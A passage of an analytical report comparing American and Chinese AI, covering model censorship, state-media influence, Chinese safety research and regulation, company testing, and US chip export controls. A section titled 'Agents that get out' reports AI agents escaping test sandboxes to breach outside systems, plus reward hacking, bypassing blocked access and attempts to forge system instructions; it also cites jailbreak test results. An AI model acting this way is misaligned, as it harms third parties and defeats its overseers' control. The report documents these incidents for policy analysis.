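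None of these studies measured whether users changed their minds. A Kenyan business that uses a Chinese model to write code may never ask it about Taiwan, and if it does, it will notice a refusal. A model that answers fluently but leaves out what the Chinese government dislikes could influence users more than one that refuses, but researchers would have to follow users over time to find out.

### Beijing's influence on American models

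American models can also repeat Chinese state media without any instruction from Beijing. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this to training data. They searched a large public training dataset for passages from articles that Chinese newspapers had printed from government scripts and articles from an official app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. They found matches in 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24 per cent.

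The researchers then gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, almost 80 per cent of its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model described China as an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 of the articles described it as a democracy.

Companies don't disclose what they train their commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues tested them indirectly, by asking the same questions in Chinese and in English. Human judges rated the Chinese answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as more favourable to the Chinese government 75 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they preferred neither language's answers. When an AI model did the judging, the figure was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Across 37 other countries, models also tended to praise governments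 more in the local language if the country's press was less free.

That last result is only a correlation, and the main tests used older models, though the researchers repeated several of the tests on newer ones. Even so, Chinese speakers abroad who use American models already get some of Beijing's views, so keeping American companies in the lead would not keep those views out of AI.

### America's record

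In online debates, some people who worry about AI causing human extinction have argued that a Chinese lead might not be much worse than an American one. They point out that if the United States built a controllable AGI, the administration in office at the time would control it, rather than democracy itself. People far from both countries are more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China. One writer imagines the United States using AI to automate its sanctions, which it has already imposed on officials of the International Criminal Court, until opposing American policy became too risky for anyone with a bank account. The same writer doubts that a country as unequal as the United States would share the wealth from superintelligence fairly.

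Some of them even see an advantage in the Chinese Communist Party's determination to stay in power, because the party might be quicker to shut down an AI that threatened its rule. But an official who reported such a threat could be punished for causing trouble, so the leaders might hear about it too late.

The usual argument that a Chinese lead would be worse is that Americans can criticise their government and vote it out. China imprisoned Liu Xiaobo after he called for an end to one-party rule, while Americans publish attacks on the president, the Pentagon and the AI companies every day. Open criticism matters for AI because somebody has to reveal a misuse or a fault before anyone can correct it. An American engineer who found one could go to the press, although they might lose their job. A Chinese engineer would have to report it privately to superiors, who might not want to know.

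One participant in these debates, who had taught at a Chinese university, said that people in China speak more freely than Westerners assume, except on a short list of forbidden subjects. AI risk is not on that list, but the treatment of the Uyghurs and criticism of the Party are, so people cannot freely discuss the government's worst uses of AI.

Elections are a weaker safeguard for foreigners, who cannot vote in them, and they protect Americans only as long as they work. Rendall and colleagues warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower an American dictator. Such a leader might no longer need voters, or soldiers willing to follow orders. The American system has a real advantage over the Chinese one, but relying on that advantage means assuming that the system would survive the technology.

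### Are several powers safer than one?

Others argue that no country should have a commanding lead. If two or more powers have comparable AI, each can deter the others, and a cruel or foolish government can do less damage to the rest of the world. Smaller countries can also bargain with more than one of them. China's Commerce Ministry appeals to this idea when it objects to an American monopoly, and so does Mark Zuckerberg when he warns against centralisation. China and Meta both trail the leading American companies, so they would gain from a more even contest.

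The argument supports a balance of power, so it counts against Anthropic's goal of a long American lead and would count equally against a long Chinese one.

How well a balance of power would hold depends on the technology. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first can expect to be destroyed in return. If AI let one side disarm the other without warning, as Aschenbrenner expects, two equal powers would each be tempted to strike first. If AI instead favours defence, or improves slowly enough for others to respond, several powers could probably coexist. But then a modest lead by either country would also be less dangerous, so it would matter less who was ahead. More powers would also raise the risk from biological weapons, because each additional government with a dangerous model might misuse or lose it.

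### If nobody can control it

All these comparisons assume that somebody controls the AI. If superintelligence escapes human control, as Tegmark expects, it will matter little whether its builders were Chinese or American. Someone who thinks this is 80 per cent likely should care about the winner's values mainly because of the 20 per cent chance that humans keep control. The builder's nationality could still affect the risk of losing control, if one country takes more care than the other.

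This argument is a good reply to people who think an American victory is enough. It doesn't show that the two governments are equally bad, and it is much less persuasive to someone as optimistic about control as Amodei.

### Opinion in other countries

Whichever country leads, people elsewhere would be affected. There are some sound surveys of their views, but none covers who should build AGI first. The closest is *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center. Across 25 countries, a median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 per cent for China and 53 per cent for the European Union. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own country and 13 per cent trusted China.

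General opinion of the United States has fallen sharply since then. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of more than 42,000 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In the 20 countries where Pew has asked every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 per cent, while China's rose from 32 to 46 per cent. The United States had the higher favourable rating in only six of the 36 countries, three of which (India, Japan and the Philippines) have territorial disputes with China.

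A median of 39 per cent of respondents said that the American government respects its people's freedoms, compared with 26 per cent for the Chinese government. But in 17 middle-income countries, 75 per cent said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45 per cent for China. These answers show what people think of the two governments now, and don't predict what either would do with AGI. Pew Research Center found that people who like a country are more likely to trust it on AI, so trust in China may have risen since 2025, but the 2026 survey doesn't show that people support Chinese AI.

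### Which claim has the best support?

The claim about repression at home has the best support. The Chinese government already uses AI to repress its people, and its own regulations require some of the censorship. However, Chinese people would suffer most from this repression, and their government doesn't need to lead the world in AI to continue it.

Researchers have good evidence that Chinese models withhold information and help, especially where China is concerned, but they haven't shown that this changes what people abroad believe. The claim that China would use AI to dominate other countries would do the most to justify racing, but it is also the least certain, because it depends on what a government would do with power it has never had.

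## How much AI safety work is done in China?

If Chinese developers are careless, and so more likely to lose control of a superintelligent system, that is a reason to keep them behind, whatever one thinks of the Chinese government. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because "safety work" can mean four things: research papers, companies' testing before they release a model, state regulation, and warnings by officials. Chinese researchers publish a lot of safety research, and the Chinese government regulates AI more heavily than the US government does. But Chinese companies reveal very little about whether their models are dangerous.

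### A word with two meanings

The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also means AI security. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety, separates the two in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It uses "safety" to mean preventing harm from accidents and misuse, and "security" to mean stopping people from attacking or compromising the AI itself.

Officials also use the word for protecting the Communist Party's hold on power. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, named six main risks from AI and put the threat to the regime's security first, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti (2026). He warned that hostile forces could use models outside Chinese control to spread messages that threatened the country's "political security". A July 2026 study found that political requirements increasingly appear in China's technical standards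 for generative AI, according to the *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China.

A Chinese company can therefore truthfully say that its model passed a safety assessment, even if the assessment dealt mostly with what the model says about politics. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, acknowledges that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns people who hope for a Chinese-American consensus on safeguards not to overlook this difference.

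### Research

Concordia keeps a database of papers and preprints on frontier AI safety to which Chinese authors made a substantial contribution. In the six months to spring 2024 it recorded nearly 15 a month, up from six a month in the seven months before. By mid-2026 the number had reached 50 to 60 a month, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month, so China could be level with them or far behind. Some of China's growth probably reflects the rise in AI papers of every kind.

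In 2024 Concordia identified 11 main research groups by looking for senior authors with at least three frontier-safety papers in about a year. Most were at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The others included the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, Microsoft Research Asia, and ByteDance, whose safety researchers worked in the United States. Shanghai AI Lab, which also develops the InternLM models, now accounts for about one in ten papers in the database.

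The most common topic of Chinese AI safety research in 2024 was alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Researchers also wrote tests of whether models seek power or help users with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. One set of tests, from a university laboratory in Tianjin, measures self-awareness and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. Another, from Shanghai AI Lab, covers harmlessness along with Chinese values such as harmony. Researchers did much less work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, at least for models of frontier size.

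More recent work is more practical. In 2025 researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published PACEbench, a benchmark in which models attack networks of several computers with real defences. Some of the seven frontier models they tested could exploit a single weakness, but none got past the defences, and the researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion predates the big jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI measured in April 2026.

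Labenz describes the Chinese papers as close counterparts of Western ones. Research presented at one event he attended cited three Western groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI as inspiration: Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. Repeating a Western study with Chinese models is useful because the companies that make them may not do it themselves. However, the number of papers is a poor guide to how safe Chinese products are, because most of the main safety groups are outside the companies, which may not apply their findings.

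A lack of money also limits the field. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that people in China do worry about AI, but that their government has not been won over to safety. It describes many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had no options beyond poorly funded doctorates and a handful of jobs. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave most of the Chinese total, largely to approved causes such as health and education. A 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register or work through an approved Chinese partner. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety.

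Government institutes therefore lead the work in China. ChinaTalk considers their work important, but points out that a young American can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the US government nor any leading laboratory cares about yet. This is much harder in China, so few Chinese organisations are in a position to criticise a company or a ministry for neglecting safety.

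### What companies reveal about their tests

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found a specific safety result for 31 of the models, and that only nine of those had the result available by the day of release.

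The 3.6 per cent figure makes the companies look worse than they probably are. According to the news site Arab48 (2026), SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model as a separate release and did not assume that a result for the main model applied to its variants. A company that tested only its best model and released ten smaller versions would score one out of 11. SemiAnalysis also warned against using the percentages to rank companies. Counting by company gives a less extreme result. In 2025, three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations.

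More importantly, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of the dangers that worry safety researchers most: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The companies may run such tests privately. DeepSeek says it evaluates its models for safety, has people attack them to find weaknesses, and is developing internal systems for managing risk. Outsiders cannot check these claims or see what the tests found.

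In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried a well-known method of bypassing safeguards on several models. DeepSeek's R1-0528 then complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI isn't neutral, but its choice of questions is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

CAICT, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of Chinese models, found a similar weakness in November 2025 when it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The models refused less than 40 per cent of the time when testers used the more advanced methods of getting round safeguards. People without expertise obtained working attack code in about a third of attempts. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable.

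Refusals matter less for an open-weight model, since users can remove the safeguards. It matters more that the developer finds out what the model can do before releasing it.

Concordia started doing some of this testing itself in 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. It released a new version of the platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July, then announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (AI Safety in China). These trends cover American as well as Chinese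 models, so they aren't evidence that Chinese models in particular are getting more dangerous. Still, a Chinese organisation was able to publish alarming results about AI at a conference that the government supports. Sina Tech's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) covered the forum where several such reports came out.

Company practice may be starting to change. In February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents. By October, according to AI Safety in China, ByteDance had created a safety department and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

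### Grades for companies in both countries

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark leads, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) contains grades from seven reviewers, including Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing. The "risk assessment" grade covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders. The "current harms" grade covers safety benchmark scores, privacy, past incidents and military use. The "existential safety" grade covers plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI.

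| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
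| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

Three American companies score well above everyone else. Below them, nationality has little to do with rank. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher overall than Elon Musk's xAI, and better than Meta on current harms. All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, which fits the lack of published tests. None has published a safety framework, a document in which a company says what it would do if a model became dangerous. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia have written one together, which Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI.

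The reviewers thought that the grades for Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. They said that leaving the long-term danger entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity". They also criticised the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

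These grades partly measure openness. The institute used public documents and a questionnaire, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company that tested carefully but did not disclose it would get a bad grade. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, just before two of the highest-graded companies had their worst incidents.

### Agents that get out

Developers train and test AI agents inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet and other people's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped one during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that summer that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. Australia said in September that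 an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal.

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers for anything similar. His *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes the same underlying problem, reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in an unintended way without doing the task properly. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that looked for answers outside the test. DeepSeek's model found another route to the code-sharing site GitHub after the company blocked access. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training.

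No Chinese laboratory has reported an agent breaking out of a properly closed sandbox or into someone else's systems, and no outside tester has found evidence of such an incident. One possible reason is that Chinese models are worse at hacking, so fewer of them could do this. Chinese companies may also run fewer agents at once because they have fewer chips. Or such incidents may have happened without being disclosed.

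Colville emphasises the last possibility. China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law does not require public disclosure either, but Hugging Face told the public about the July attack before OpenAI gave its own account, and Colville doubts that a Chinese victim would speak up as readily. He also notes that Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws GLM-5.3 had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, expects the same reaction to a serious incident. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she points to COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing would not share what had happened.

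So the lack of Chinese incidents is weak evidence that Chinese laboratories are careful. The American incidents suggest that published tests don't prove safety, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish more tests than almost anyone.

### What the state requires

China's strongest rules require chatbots to pass a security assessment, be registered and meet content requirements before public release. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised other rules that require companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents. The government has also banned AI romantic partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

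These rules mostly concern applications and their effect on users. SemiAnalysis notes that they don't require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities, or to publish the results. Most of them wouldn't apply to a company that built a dangerous model and used it only in its own laboratory. But the government can already hold back a product until officials are satisfied, as it did with Baidu's chatbot in 2023. If officials decided to test whether models help users with biological weapons, they could add the test to an existing procedure.

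China addresses the larger dangers through softer measures. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under China's internet regulator and writes most of the important standards on AI safety. It published a national safety framework in 2024, a second version in September 2025 and a third on 14 September 2026. The third version warns that models may take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive the people who test them and hide what they can do. It says AI must stay under human control. American safety researchers have the same worries, but according to SemiAnalysis the framework creates no binding duties that depend on a model's abilities.

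In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, which ChinaTalk calls arguably the most consequential safety body in China. Its chairman, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Lab and told the first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. One of the vice-chairmen comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. TC260's priorities for the year include agents, safeguards, data protection and human-like chatbots, according to AI Safety in China. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities also began work in July on a safety benchmark for large models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and false statements.

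Chinese officials can move quickly when a risk is immediate. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent act on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned about it on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team followed in March. A week later the Ministry of State Security published advice titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program safely.

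### Who tests for loss of control?

China's self-described counterpart to UK AISI and CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It is a network of existing institutions, and in mid-2025 it did not appear designed to test models. According to ChinaTalk, it started without its own budget or staff. Its members include influential people such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, so it may still affect policy.

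CAICT comes closer to the British and American bodies, because it does test models. In its November 2025 report, CAICT recommended that the government rank AI risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries. It gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control over AGI, because it thought the harm would be very severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

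CAICT's ranking is reasonable for someone who thinks AGI is far away. Zhang Yaqin, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said in December 2025 that truly autonomous AGI would take 15 to 20 years. If Amodei is right that powerful AI could arrive within a few years, the ranking is a serious mistake, because preparation that starts after the danger becomes likely may come too late.

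In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. The first results it published that year covered only agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many struggled to refuse unsafe tasks. CAICT does not usually name the models it tests, so its results give companies little public incentive to improve.

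### What officials and their advisers say

The Communist Party's press now publishes warnings to officials about extreme risks from AI. On 30 September 2026 Zeng Yi wrote in *Study Times*, a newspaper for officials, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence, by which he meant AI more intelligent than people, until it is guaranteed to be controllable. He warned of a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a law that would let the State Council suspend the development of AI systems that pose extreme risks.

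Both men are advisers rather than decision-makers, and China has no general AI law yet. Their proposals also conflict with what companies want. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that one of the company's goals is AI that can improve itself, whereas Zeng wants people to stay involved in any such improvement.

The state's reaction to foreign warnings has been colder. When Amodei urged developers in September to slow down, *China Daily* called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer thinks that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. This seems right, since TC260 published its new framework within days of Amodei's essay and described many of the same dangers.

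### How far apart are the two countries?

The clearest difference is between the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published reports on dangerous abilities for some of their major models, and no Chinese company has published anything as broad. The two countries' whole industries are harder to compare. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure to compare with its 3.6 per cent, and a count that included every small American model since 2021 might also be low. According to AI News's summary, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that almost every frontier developer reports how capable its models are, but fewer report the results of tests for responsible AI.

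The American government does less than the Chinese government to control what reaches the public. American companies' precautions are therefore largely voluntary, and the four companies that weakened their promises to stop did so partly because competitors might not stop. China's rules are harder to abandon, but they are strongest on political content and weakest on dangers that could kill large numbers of people.

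Chinese companies have a partial excuse for testing less. They have far fewer staff, and their models usually match American ones that have already been in use for months, so some of the risks are known. The excuse is weaker for open-weight models, which a company cannot withdraw if something goes wrong. It would no longer apply if a Chinese laboratory took the lead, because that laboratory would be the first to find out what such a capable model could do. Judging by public information, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not ready for that, and OpenAI was not ready in July 2026.

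## Do export controls slow a rival's AI, and at what cost?

The United States tries to keep Chinese laboratories behind mainly by limiting their compute. It restricts sales of AI chips, the memory that goes into them and the machines that make both. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, wants to keep the controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he writes that they aim to make it hard for China to develop or run AI models at scale. Like Anthropic, he regards compute as China's main weakness.

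### Why the chips are hard to replace

An AI chip combines silicon that does the calculations with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the data. Designers can make a chip faster by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre, using bigger pieces of silicon, or putting several pieces in one package, according to a 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

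Making the densest chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light to print very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and it cannot sell them to China. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, notes that Japan and the Netherlands have joined the United States in tightening their rules on chipmaking technology. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, uses older ones and has to print some layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chip. Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

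Memory is the tighter limit for now. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips, which is difficult. At the start of 2026, China's largest memory company made too little of it to supply hundreds of thousands of Huawei chips. About half the chips Huawei planned to make that year use slower memory instead.

As a result, Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does roughly half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei makes up for this by linking more chips together, which works only if it can make enough of them. One of its systems connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

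### What a laboratory does with less compute

A laboratory that is short of compute runs fewer experiments and so finds fewer new methods. It can train a smaller model or spend longer on the same one. It can also turn users away, but it loses revenue that would have paid for more chips.

Chinese AI companies have had to choose how to use limited computing power. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, says DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read because it wanted the compute for training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July. Engineers at both companies and at Alibaba said their research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity.

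According to McGuire, DeepSeek has said several times that compute is its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The shortage is almost certainly real, because rationing paying customers is expensive. Executives can still have reasons to exaggerate it, since a shortage excuses slow progress and may persuade officials to allow more imports.

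### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the export controls, has revised them repeatedly as companies found ways around them.

- October 2022: BIS banned sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and goods for supercomputers, as it recounts in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
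- October 2023: The first rule had depended partly on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia could sell China fast chips with slower connections. BIS replaced that test with "performance density", which compares a chip's power with its size. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop companies from sending chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.
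- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. It also put 140 more organisations on its blacklist.
- January 2025: In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. A separate rule made chip manufacturers check their customers more carefully. TSMC had made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.
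- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It also warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

### The reversals over Nvidia's chips

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker version of its H200, to comply with US export rules. China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the US government began requiring an export licence for the chip. The US lifted this restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20. McGuire thinks Beijing was holding out for something better.

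On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Under the government's conditions, American exporters must show that the sales do not come at the expense of American buyers, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews.

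Few if any H200s seem to have reached China under these licences in the first months. According to the newsletter AI Central, the American conditions required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told Chinese companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. In April 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. In November a House committee said the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by CFR. The approvals are evidence of a looser policy, but companies may never deliver the chips.

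### The rule on foreign data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in Malaysia. BIS released a rule on 16 November to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a small amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 chips, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands.

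Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

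The rule still has several gaps. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says it does not cover data centres inside the United States, though the article expects BIS to clarify this. Chinese companies are already looking for ways to rent there and in Europe through firms with no obvious link to China. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and some of the companies that need this exemption, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, build advanced models too.

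Enforcement is the biggest uncertainty. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which surprised a Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule came out just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal over a customer suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will now be strict about enforcement.

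The first effects were visible within days. A Dubai data-centre company that serves Alibaba gave up a $49 million land deal in Malaysia, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, another Wall Street Journal report. Tom's Hardware reports that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. But existing operators have until February 2027 to comply, and BIS is taking comments until January, so the rule could still change. Congress is considering further measures, including a power to block particular export licences.

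### Where the 4 per cent estimate comes from

Anthropic supports its case for tighter controls with an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. The figures come from McGuire's December 2025 article. He multiplied the number of chips each company would make by their performance, which he took from the companies' published plans.

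The 4 and 2 per cent figures come from a scenario deliberately generous to Huawei. It assumes Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice as many as in McGuire's middle scenario. McGuire assumes 6.75 million chips for Nvidia in 2026 and about 10.1 million in 2027. In the middle scenario, Huawei's share falls to 1 per cent by 2027. Anthropic does not mention the two scenarios, but it chose the one less favourable to its argument.

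Epoch AI later reached a similar result using a different method. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, including old stockpiles and smuggling, and calculated how many chips that memory would support. For 2026, it estimated 1.5 million chips, with less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, or at most 6 per cent if the uncertain figures all favoured Huawei. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028.

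These estimates cover only one Chinese company and one American company, so they leave out other Chinese designers, as well as Google and Amazon, which make their own chips. They also compare the chips' rated performance, and Epoch thinks the real gap is wider because Nvidia has better software. None of this is likely to change the finding that China makes a small fraction of the computing power that American companies design.

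Some analysts expect China to catch up faster. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, says that Chinese high-bandwidth memory is only one generation behind, whereas Epoch says two. Agent Scout (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese chips will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026, up from about a tenth in 2023. This is compatible with McGuire's figures, because Chinese chipmakers can win half of a market that is short of chips and still make very few by world standards.

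### Smuggled and rented chips

China has far more compute than its own factories could supply. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, which favours tighter controls, put the total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. It estimated that Chinese companies rented 24 per cent of their computing power abroad and got another 22 per cent from smuggled chips. If that is right, nearly half of China's compute came through routes that the controls, as they stood in October, either did not cover or failed to block.

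Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number in two ways. One starts with the chips reported missing in indictments and news stories, equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each probably sells. Together they give a central estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's compute at the time, but the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because Epoch had to guess how much smuggling gets caught.

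Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese trade records show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

American inspectors have struggled to keep up with chip smuggling. In December 2025 an American officer went to a warehouse in South-East Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers and was shown dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. According to an indictment, the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The US government had only eight such officers worldwide in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026.

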